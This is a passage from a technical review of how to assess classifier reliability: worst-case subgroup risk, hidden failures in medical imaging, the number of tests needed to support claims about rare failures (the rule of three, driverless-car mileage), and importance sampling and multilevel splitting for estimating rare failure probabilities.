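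Both numbers are easier to interpret than the radius of a divergence ball. In this example, raising the weak group's share from 5% to 20% requires a χ² radius of about 0.24, and raising it to 100% requires 9.5. Few hospital managers could say which radius suits their patients. Duchi and Namkoong leave open how to choose the divergence and radius. One of their heuristics is to divide the data into five groups by label value and choose the settings that do best on the worst group.

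### Estimating the worst case from test data

In the example, Z has two values and the assessor can simply count errors in each group. With several attributes, or continuous ones such as age and location, hardly any two test cases share the same value of Z. Each case yields one loss, and the conditional risk behind it is never observable. Li and colleagues first estimate the conditional risk, and then its tail:

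1. Split the labelled test data into several parts and set one aside. None of the data may come from the classifier's training set.
2. On the remaining parts, train a second model to predict the classifier's loss from Z by minimising the squared error. Its prediction μ̂(Z) is the estimate of the conditional risk. Find the threshold that a fraction α of the predictions exceed.
3. On the part set aside, compute the CVaR of the predictions with the minimisation formula.
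4. Correct the bias. For every case above the threshold, subtract the predicted loss from the actual loss. Add up the differences, divide by α times the number of cases in this part, and add the result to the figure from step 3.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn and average the results.

Suppose the second model correctly picks out the weak 5% in the example but predicts an error rate of 15% for it. Step 3 then gives 15%. The actual error rate among those cases is 21%, so step 4 adds the missing six percentage points.

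The correction can't help if the second model selects the wrong cases. If it predicts 15% for a random twentieth of the population, step 4 subtracts 13 points, leaving 2%. When the threshold is accurate, the corrected figure is in effect the actual average loss of the selected cases. These cases are a real subpopulation of size α, so apart from sampling error the estimate can be too low but not too high. A low estimate may therefore mean that the classifier is robust, or only that the second model failed to find its weaknesses.

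Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error of the corrected estimate shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases, even if the error of μ̂ shrinks only as n^(−1/3). They also derive a confidence interval. But their error bounds for finite samples are proportional to 1/α, so they double when the assessor halves the size of the subpopulation.

Their medical example uses data from 4,788 patients on the blood thinner warfarin, whose best dose can differ between patients by a factor of ten. The models predict a dose rather than a class, but the method is the same for any loss. To guarantee good performance for patients over 50 of every race, Li and colleagues suggest setting α to the share of the smallest such group, which is 5%. They then let Z include everything known about each patient and compared linear regression with three other methods. Linear regression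 performed as well as the more complex models at every α. At 5%, all four did badly, with losses up to six times the average.

The image experiment is a better test because later data showed whether the worst-case estimate was a useful warning. Li and colleagues assessed four networks that sorted satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. They used 11,483 images from 2013 or earlier for the assessment, then compared the results with performance on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Three networks were first trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection. The fourth was a version of CLIP, which was first trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The losses below are cross-entropy.

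| Network | Accuracy, to 2013 | Loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–18 | Loss, 2016–18 | Accuracy, Africa 2016–18 | Loss, Africa 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

On the earlier images, the four networks had nearly the same accuracy, and DenseNet IRM had the best average loss. CLIP had the best worst-case estimate when Z consisted of location, date, region and cloud cover, and its lead grew as α shrank. On the later images, CLIP did best by every measure, with a wide lead in loss for Africa, the region where all four networks were least accurate.

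The average loss was also of some use as a guide. DenseNet IRM had the second-lowest loss on the later images, although its accuracy was the lowest. The estimate correctly identified CLIP as the best network, but this single success is weak evidence for the method because only four networks were compared and CLIP was already known to cope well with changed images. None of the networks was reliable on the African images, and even CLIP got 62% of them wrong.

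### Hidden subgroups in medical imaging

The satellite images came with records of place and date, but medical datasets often don't record the attribute that matters. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave the name "hidden stratification" to unrecognised subsets of a class that affect how well a model performs.

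A clear example is a network that detects pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, but 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated and least needed a diagnosis.

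A hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 had a smaller weakness, finding 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The test included just 38 subtle fractures, so the detector missed about four. On a third dataset, of bone and joint X-rays, the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered that gap clinically unimportant because the disease is seldom urgent or unexpected.

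They compared three ways to find such groups. Experts can label subclasses in advance, which takes a lot of work and misses any they don't think of. Experts can also inspect the model's errors for patterns, as the radiologist did. The third way is to use software to cluster the images by the network's internal features and look for clusters with many errors. Clustering worked well for pneumothorax, where only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. It did not separate the known subgroups in the bone and joint X-rays.

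### Where the gaps stand now

Larger models and datasets have not removed the gaps. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) tested chest X-ray models trained on up to 3.5 million images. Performance was 3% lower for non-white patients, 5% lower for outpatients, and 6% lower on Fujifilm scanners than on scanners from the manufacturer with the best results. The models did slightly better for women. But in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a different network did better for men and worst for patients under 40 on all three datasets with the necessary records. An assessor therefore can't take a list of weak groups from one system and apply it to another.

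*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden groups in a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. The classifier, which detects enlarged hearts, was 87% accurate overall. Across groups based on recorded attributes, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. Clustering the images using the classifier's predictions and the features of a separate, general-purpose image model produced 15 groups, across which accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. The way the X-ray was taken, such as from the front or the side, distinguished these groups more strongly than age, sex or race did.

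The 61% needs careful interpretation because the clustering used the classifier's predictions, so the worst group consists largely of images that received a positive prediction. The classifier labelled almost every heart in this group enlarged, and 61% of them were. This shows that the classifier gave many false alarms, but the group does not identify a kind of patient. Another group, mostly men with a high body mass index, is more worrying. The classifier found only about 10% of their enlarged hearts, give or take ten percentage points. Its accuracy for them was 89%, better than its overall accuracy, because most of them had normal hearts. A worst-case search that counted every error equally would have missed this group.

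Clustering may also miss failures caused by properties of the image signal. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation in the image, so their internal features may not reveal a group of images that differs in that way. Using features from a separate model, as Bissoto and colleagues do, may reduce this problem but does not rule it out.

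Some gaps are easier to fix than a worst-group error rate suggests. A medical classifier usually outputs a score, and calls an image positive if the score exceeds a threshold. If one group's scores are all slightly higher, that group gets more false alarms, even if the classifier ranks sick people above healthy ones as well as in other groups. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers in two hospitals. Within each hospital, they found no statistically significant difference between races in any classifier's AUC, which measures this ranking ability. At the shared threshold, however, false-positive rates differed significantly for 107 classifiers in one hospital, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays, and for 54 in the other, with a median gap of six. They suggest examining each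 group's threshold before retraining the model.

They also warn that measured error rates will differ between groups by chance, even if the classifier is equally good for all of them. For instance, if ten groups of 100 images all have a true error rate of 10%, the highest and lowest measured rates will typically be about nine percentage points apart. Picking out the worst group after the test therefore exaggerates its error rate, so the assessor should either correct for the number of groups or measure that group again on new data.

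### Can training repair a weak group?

The usual method is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the classifier to minimise its average loss on whichever named group currently has the highest average loss.

Training to reduce the loss of the worst group can fail when a large network memorises its training data. If the network fits every training example almost perfectly, the training loss is close to zero in every group, and there is no worst group left to improve. The network may still often misclassify new members of a small group. Li and colleagues cite work on this problem by Sagawa and colleagues, which found it important to use regularisation, which restrains the fit, for example by penalising large parameters or stopping training early. With enough regularisation, the training losses again show which groups the network handles badly.

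Bissoto and colleagues tried group DRO on a cluster that contained many patients with pacemakers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy patients, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% for pacemaker cases. They had only 200 such images to test on, which gives the 70% figure a standard error of at least about three points, so the improvement could be noise.

A much larger study found little benefit. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the health records of 212,140 hospital patients, plus two intensive-care datasets with 21,139 and 30,680 patients. Their models predicted death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days. They compared ordinary training on all patients together with training a separate model for each group, giving every group equal weight, selecting the model with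 the best worst-group result, and five versions of DRO.

With few exceptions, none of these did better than the baseline for each group of patients. When predicting deaths, the baseline had an AUC of 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 45 but only 0.73 for those aged 75 to 90. DRO slightly improved the accuracy of the predicted probabilities for the oldest patients but did not close the AUC gap. When the groups were age bands, it made predictions worse for some younger patients. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving on ordinary training may require more data from the groups with poor predictions, or less noise in the prediction problem.

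Their models used health records, from which it may be impossible to predict the outcome well for some patients. Changing the training objective is more likely to help with an X-ray in which a visible pneumothorax was overlooked, because the image contains the necessary information. Even so, if an assessor finds a group on which the classifier does poorly, this change may not fix the problem. The other options are to collect more data, adjust the threshold, or send those patients' images to a doctor. Bissoto and colleagues recommend the last option for groups such as men with a high body mass index.

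### Choosing the attributes and the size of the set

The worst case over subpopulations depends on the choice of Z, so an assessor could get a good result by choosing attributes that hide the problem. In the example with error rates of 1% and 21%, if the weak group is spread evenly over all the recorded attributes, the conditional risk is 2% everywhere, and so is the worst case at any α. If an attribute picks out a tenth of the population that includes the whole weak group, the error rate for the worst twentieth is 11%. It reaches 21% only if an attribute isolates the weak group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the related point that methods for protecting groups in medical imaging generally assume that someone already knows the groups or can approximate them.

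Adding attributes reduces this problem. The new set can still pick out every subpopulation that the old one could, so the true worst case cannot fall and may rise. Li and colleagues' method also accepts complicated attributes, such as a numerical summary of a text description. But each added attribute makes the conditional risk harder to estimate, and no choice of recorded attributes would have revealed the chest drains if the records did not mention them.

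Adding attributes to Z also strengthens the opposite objection, that the worst case is too pessimistic. If Z contains the whole input and its correct label, the subpopulation can consist entirely of errors, and the method reduces to CVaR over single inputs. When Li and colleagues added the correct class to Z in the satellite experiment, the worst-case losses became much higher because the subpopulation could then concentrate on the hardest classes. They acknowledge that their measure may be too conservative when some combinations of attributes belong together more naturally than others. The worst twentieth may consist of unrelated cases that no real change would bring together.

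The figure matters even if the mix never changes. In the example, a patient in the weak group faces a 21% chance of error today, compared with 2% across the whole hospital. It is fair to call 21% a pessimistic forecast for the hospital, but it is the current error rate for patients in that group.

If the assessor wants a forecast, measuring the shift is better than assuming the worst. In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) run a detector for unfamiliar images alongside the classifier. They estimate the true share of unfamiliar images from the share the detector flags and its known rates of false alarms and misses. If it flags 13.5% of images, catches 90% of unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, the true share is (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 10%. If the classifier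 is 98% accurate on familiar images and 70% accurate on unfamiliar ones, its expected accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%.

Across five datasets, these estimates were typically within one to ten percentage points of the true accuracy, and closer to it than the conventional test result was. They can reveal a large decline, but are too coarse to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 3% one. The method also needs an accuracy figure for unfamiliar images, which must come from labelled examples of similar shifts, and it produces its estimate only once the classifier is in use. Before then, an assessor can at least restrict the ambiguity set to changes that seem plausible.

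## How many tests does a claim about rare failures need?

An error rate of 2% shows up clearly in a test of 10,000 images, but a failure that occurs once in a million decisions probably will not. The assessor then has to work out how much they can conclude from a test without failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier fails on each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that it completes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is only 5%:

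(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million decisions therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.7 for 50%.

The 95% means that a classifier with a failure probability p above 3/n would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The probability that p is below 3/n can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how plausible low values of p were before the test.

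Each failure during the test raises the bound:

| Failures in n tests | 95% upper bound on p | Tests needed to show p ≤ 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

In a test on 10,000 images, the hypothetical classifier E missed no pedestrians and the hypothetical classifier F missed two. F's measured miss rate is 0.02%, but its true rate could be as high as 0.063%. E's true rate could be as high as 0.03%, so the test does not rule out that E misses more pedestrians than F.

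The tester has to fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose a classifier's failure rate is exactly one in a million decisions, and the tester plans three million tests but extends them to 4.7 million if one failure occurs. The classifier then passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

### The error of an estimate

An assessor may want an estimate of p, not just an upper bound. The natural estimate is the share of tests that failed, which has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is about

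1/√(np)

On average, n tests of a classifier with failure probability p produce np failures, and the precision of an estimate of p depends on how many failures occur. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 100/p tests. At p = 0.00001 that is ten million tests, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, call prohibitive even for a single image classifier. Whether it is prohibitive depends on the type of test. A small network can process ten million slightly altered copies of labelled images with fairly little computation, but ten million new photographs would all need labels. Methods that steer the sampling towards failures can reduce the number of tests needed.

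CVaR has the same problem, since it averages only the worst αn of n test results. If m is the average amount by which these losses exceed VaR and s is their standard deviation, the standard error for small α is roughly

√((m² + s²)/(αn))

With 10,000 images, CVaR at α = 0.001 is the average loss over the ten worst results. F's CVaR was 20.8, almost entirely because of its two missed pedestrians, and a third miss would have raised it to 30.7. If F's true miss rate is 0.02%, about one in seven repeats of the test would contain no misses, and F's CVaR in those repeats would be 1.0, the same as E's.

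Heavy tails make the CVaR estimate less precise. With 10,000 results and α = 0.01, the tail contains 100 results. If the losses follow an exponential distribution, the relative error of CVaR is about 2.5%. If the probability of a loss above x falls as 1/x³, the error is about 6.7%. If it falls as 1/x² or more slowly, the variance is infinite and the formula no longer applies. At 1/x^1.5, for example, halving the error takes roughly eight times as many tests, instead of the usual four.

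The sample CVaR is also too low on average, because the minimisation picks the η that gives the lowest value on that sample. With a heavy tail, a typical sample lacks the rare, very large losses that contribute much of the true CVaR, so the estimate may look stable until one occurs.

### Bounds for an unknown distribution

The rule of three can also give a bound on VaR without assuming anything about the shape of the loss distribution. Let M be the highest loss in n independent tests. M is below the VaR at level q only if all n results fell outside the worst fraction q of outcomes, and the probability of that is at most (1 − q)ⁿ. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) also uses this fact to bound CVaR.

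CVaR needs one more piece of information, the maximum possible loss ℓ. With 95% confidence, at most a fraction q ≈ 3/n of outcomes are worse than M. In the least favourable case they all have the maximum loss and fill a share q/α of the tail, while the rest of the tail has a loss of M. For q < α, the method of Akella and colleagues therefore reduces to

CVaR_α ≤ M + (q/α)(ℓ − M)

They tested the method on a simulation of three wheeled robots that had to reach their goals while staying at least 15 cm apart. The loss was the negative of each run's robustness value, which by construction was never below −0.1, so the loss was at most ℓ = 0.1. For α = 0.1 and q = 0.02, they needed 149 runs, and the bound is 0.8M + 0.02. If the worst run had a robustness value of 0.03, then M = −0.03 and the bound is −0.004, so the worst tenth of runs satisfies the specification on average. If the worst run had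 a robustness value of 0.02, the bound would be +0.004 and the assessor could not conclude this, even though none of the 149 runs violated the specification.

Akella and colleagues repeated the 149 runs 50 times and compared the bounds with an estimate from 20,000 runs. All 50 bounds were above the estimate, although 95% confidence would allow two or three to fall below it.

Classifier E's worst observed loss was 1 on a scale up to 100, and its measured CVaR was 1.0. Its bound at α = 0.001 is 1 + 0.3 × 99 = 30.7. The bound for F, calculated from its two misses, is about 63. E does better on the test, but neither bound justifies much confidence.

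No such bound is possible unless the loss has a maximum. A loss of any size could occur with a probability of one in a billion, and a thousand tests would almost never reveal it. The method therefore works for severity scores with a fixed maximum but not for cross-entropy, which has no upper limit.

### Ultra-high reliability

In 1993, Butler and Finelli described the same problem for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Software that just meets this requirement runs for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take about 114 years.

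Such requirements are more reasonable than they sound. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

A possible shortcut is to track how the failure rate drops as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. The extrapolated rate reached the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system, where total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures while the estimated mean time to failure grew less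 than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy does not reduce the testing needed, because an assessor would have to test just as much to show that the redundant programs fail independently. If three programs do fail independently, each making one error in a million runs, a majority vote among them goes wrong about three times in a trillion, and the assessor has to demonstrate only the modest failure rate of each program. But if two programs fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

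Littlewood and Strigini give one reason why two systems' errors may not be independent, which is that some inputs are harder than others. This also applies to neural networks. Suppose 1% of images are hard, and each of two networks independently misclassifies a tenth of the hard images and no others. Each has an error rate of 0.1%. If errors were independent across all images, both networks would be wrong on one image in a million, but here both are wrong on one in 10,000.

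The test time needed also depends on how often the system makes a decision. Butler and Finelli held the time for each test at a tenth of a second and varied how often the system received an input. At ten inputs per second, the expected test time for their requirement was over a million years. At one input per day it was 1.3 years, and at one per month it was 16 days. A classifier that reads a few scans a day is therefore easier to test to a given failure rate per day than one that reads a camera feed continuously, provided that someone can supply and label the scans.

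In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that the limit on validating software applies to a claim and a confidence level together, and depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. They reject the frequent reading of their 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that the main source of doubt may then become whether the test equipment, and the procedure that decides whether each output was correct, can be trusted. They also mention a proposed British nuclear reactor whose protection system must fail at most once in a billion demands. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take three billion demands without a failure.

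According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### How many miles show that a car is safe?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same calculation to driverless cars, using national US figures for 2013 as the benchmark. The last two columns below extend the calculation to injuries and crashes, and to a fleet that has driven 50 million miles.

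| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without this outcome to show a rate no worse | Expected number in 50 million miles at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 0.5 |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 39 |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 95 |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate equal to the human rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

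Real fleets have since driven enough to settle some of these questions. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Waymo's robotaxis drove 20.9 million driverless miles in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.0 million in Los Angeles in 2024. Other operators publish little or no mileage. IIHS explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that American companies have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders often cannot calculate a crash rate.

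According to The Drive, the IIHS comparison covered about 50 million driverless miles and about 222 billion miles driven by humans. NetChoice, a technology industry association, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. At the human rates in the table, 50 million miles would produce dozens of injuries and crashes, so chance probably doesn't explain differences this large. In Austin, however, the crash rate was slightly above the human rate, which TechSpot attributes to limited mileage there.

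Those miles are too few to establish much about deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as the average American driver would have a 58% chance of driving 50 million miles without a death. Even if no deaths occurred over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be six per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Waymo's total has grown since 2024, but its cars would need to drive more than five times the mileage in the study without a death to bring that upper bound down to the human rate. A large reduction in injuries makes a large increase in deaths less plausible, but this inference relies on the two having similar causes, and a car that is excellent at avoiding minor collisions could still have a rare fault that kills people.

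The human benchmark is uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, so the benchmark may understate how often human drivers crash.

### Using evidence from before the test

A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and uses the test results to update it. Littlewood and Strigini show what happens if the assessor begins with no knowledge of the rate. After a time t₀ without failures, the probability of surviving a further time t is

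t₀/(t₀ + t)

The system therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ without failing. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. An assessor who tests it for only a thousand hours can claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours only if they believed before the test that it had an even chance of running for almost that long.

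Specifying a whole prior is difficult, and its shape at very low failure rates can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief, such as "there is a 90% chance that this system never fails". It then assumes the least favourable prior that fits the statement. For a claim that the failure probability is at most p, this puts the other 10% just above p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. If θ is the initial probability of perfection, confidence in the claim after n tests without a failure is at least

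θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

For 95% confidence in at most one failure per million decisions, this gives:

| Initial probability of perfection | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 75% | 1.8 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | none |

Prior evidence that a system is perfect can reduce the number of tests needed, but only if that evidence is strong. An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the system is perfect needs almost as many tests as the rule of three requires, and one who starts out 10% confident needs more. A single failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system is not perfect.

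Perfection is plausible for a short program that a team has proved correct, but hardly for a network that classifies photographs. The assessor could instead start from a 90% belief that the failure probability is at most one in ten million. The same method then requires about 830,000 tests, a similar reduction, but the assessor has to justify belief in a bound ten times stricter than the one in the final claim.

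A good development record is one possible source of evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it accumulates slowly. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes, and each must be a product that met an equally strict requirement. The products must also be similar, and there is no accepted measure of similarity. Mathematical proofs are another source, but they can contain mistakes or rest on a wrong description of the real system. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that no one was recording how often supposedly proved properties turned out to be false.

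The prior must also exclude the results of the test itself. If the assessor became 90% confident because the classifier passed its first 500,000 tests, counting those tests again would exaggerate the evidence.

### What breaks the counts

All these calculations assume n independent tests of one unchanged system under the conditions in which it will operate.

Three million camera frames may not be enough to support a claim of one failure in a million, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and errors on them tend to occur together. At ten frames per second, three million frames cover only 83 hours of driving. If 10,000 images come from 100 drives, with 100 images each, and the correlation between losses within a drive is 0.1, they estimate the average loss only as precisely as about 920 independent images would. If the classifier gets either every image from a drive right or every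 one wrong, the 10,000 images amount to only 100 independent tests.

Earlier tests may no longer count once the software changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair other than running the new version for a long time. Retraining a neural network changes more than most repairs do, since it can alter every parameter and therefore decisions on images unrelated to the original failure. Driverless mileage collected over several years also combines software versions. The total may describe the safety of the service over that period, but it overstates how far the newest version has driven.

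More tests can compensate for an unrepresentative test distribution if the assessor can limit how unrepresentative it is. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in operation as in the test, the failure probability in operation is at most w times that in the test. The same limit on reweighting defines CVaR at α = 1/w. With w = 20, supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million decisions takes 60 million failure-free tests instead of three million. If some inputs occur in operation but never in the test, w is infinite and no number of tests is enough.

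The tester also has to recognise a failure when it happens. If the labels reveal only half of the classifier's errors, n tests with no recorded failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n. If the classifier and the person labelling the images tend to make the same mistakes, more tests of the same kind won't reveal them.

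## How can failures too rare to appear in tests be estimated?

If a classifier fails once in a billion decisions, it will classify almost all randomly sampled test inputs correctly. An assessor can instead steer the sampling towards failures, extrapolate from near misses, or analyse the network's parameters without running it on any inputs. Each approach assumes a probability distribution over inputs, called an input model, and the resulting estimate can be badly wrong if that distribution is wrong.

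### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests dangerous inputs more often than they occur, then corrects for this. The assessor draws the test inputs from a second distribution, the "proposal", which favours inputs that seem likely to cause failures. Each failure then counts with a weight equal to the input's probability under the input model, p(x), divided by its probability under the proposal, g(x). With n tests, the estimate is

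failure probability ≈ (1/n) × (sum of p(x)/g(x) over the tests that failed)

Suppose one road scene in 10,000 is a foggy night, and a classifier misses a pedestrian in 1% of those scenes and never in others. Its failure probability is one in a million. If the assessor makes foggy nights half of a test of 10,000 scenes, the classifier will fail in about 50 of them. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million, with a relative error of about 14%. Plain sampling would need 50 million scenes to produce as many failures.

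Suppose the classifier also fails on 40% of scenes with low sun on a wet road, which make up one scene in 100,000 and which the assessor did not think of. The true failure probability is then five in a million. The test includes only 5,000 scenes that are not foggy nights, so the chance that it contains even one low-sun failure is about 2%. Otherwise, the assessor gets the same estimate as before, with the same small error bar, and it is a fifth of the true value. If a low-sun failure does turn up, it has a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 200 in a million. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that the average over many repeats of the test is correct, but an assessor usually runs the test once, and a single run will probably give an estimate that is too low.

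Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observed this problem in small language models with one, two and four layers. A network "failed" when it ranked one particular token (a word or part of a word) above all others, which happened on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. The true frequencies came from a benchmark by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who had run about 4.3 billion random inputs through each network. For the rarest tokens, two importance sampling methods often found no triggering texts, so they estimated the frequency as zero.

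Wu and Hilton's evaluation avoided estimates of zero by adjusting every method's estimates using the known true probabilities. An assessor couldn't make this adjustment, because those probabilities are what the assessor is trying to estimate. Even these benchmark probabilities are imprecise for the rarest events, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

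### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Importance sampling also works poorly for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. If the noise in each pixel is independent, an image's weight is the product of one ratio per pixel. A ratio of 1.01 on each of 784 pixels gives a weight of about 2,400, so a few images can dominate the estimate. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951 that approaches a rare event in stages.

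The method needs a property function s(x), which measures how close the network comes to violating a property on input x. The network violates the property when s(x) ≥ 0. To test a classifier on a slightly altered image, Webb and colleagues take the class that the network chose for the original image and subtract its score on the altered image from the highest score of any other class. If the original decision was correct, this difference is the negative of the margin. The method estimates the failure probability P(s(X) ≥ 0), where X is a random input from the input model.

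Choose rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, with L_K = 0. An input can only reach a level by also reaching all the lower ones, so the failure probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(s(X) ≥ 0) = P(s(X) ≥ L₁) × P(s(X) ≥ L₂ | s(X) ≥ L₁) × … × P(s(X) ≥ 0 | s(X) ≥ L_{K−1})

If the levels are close together, none of these probabilities is small, and ordinary sampling can estimate each of them. In the adaptive version, the algorithm chooses the levels as it goes:

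1. Draw N inputs from the input model and compute s for each.
2. Set the next level at the value that the highest 10% of them reach, or at zero if that value is above zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the fraction of inputs at or above this level. Stop if the level is zero.
4. Discard the inputs below the level. Replace them by copying survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
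5. Move each copy by a series of Markov chain steps. Each step proposes a small random change to the input and rejects it if s would fall below the current level. Otherwise it accepts the change with a probability of 1 or p(new)/p(old), whichever is smaller.
6. Return to step 2 with the new inputs.

Copying produces many duplicates, and the Markov chain steps separate them. After enough steps, the copies spread over all the inputs above the level in the proportions given by the input model. If the input model is uniform over small changes to an image, the algorithm accepts every proposal that stays within the permitted changes and above the level.

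With a 10% quantile, each level multiplies the estimate by 0.1, so estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about nine levels. If N is 10,000 and the inputs at each level are independent, each factor has a relative error of about 3%, and the product of all nine has a relative error of about 9%. With 1,000 Markov chain steps per copy, the calculation runs the network about 80 million times. Plain sampling would need about 120 billion runs for the same precision.

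Webb and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which is possible for a network this small, had already shown which of 500 properties the network could violate. The algorithm found violations of all 172 of those properties and none of the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs missed the eight with the rarest violations. On larger networks, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work.

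| Network | Plain sampling, per estimate | Multilevel splitting, per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Car collisions, six inputs | 10 billion samples, about 3 minutes | About 3 seconds |
| Digits and small photographs, two hidden layers of 256 units | 5 billion samples, about 20 minutes | A few minutes |
| Small photographs in 100 classes, about 2 million parameters | 5 million samples, about an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

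Keeping more than 10% of the inputs at each level biased the estimates for the rarest events. Photographs needed more Markov chain steps than digits, which have about a quarter as many input values.

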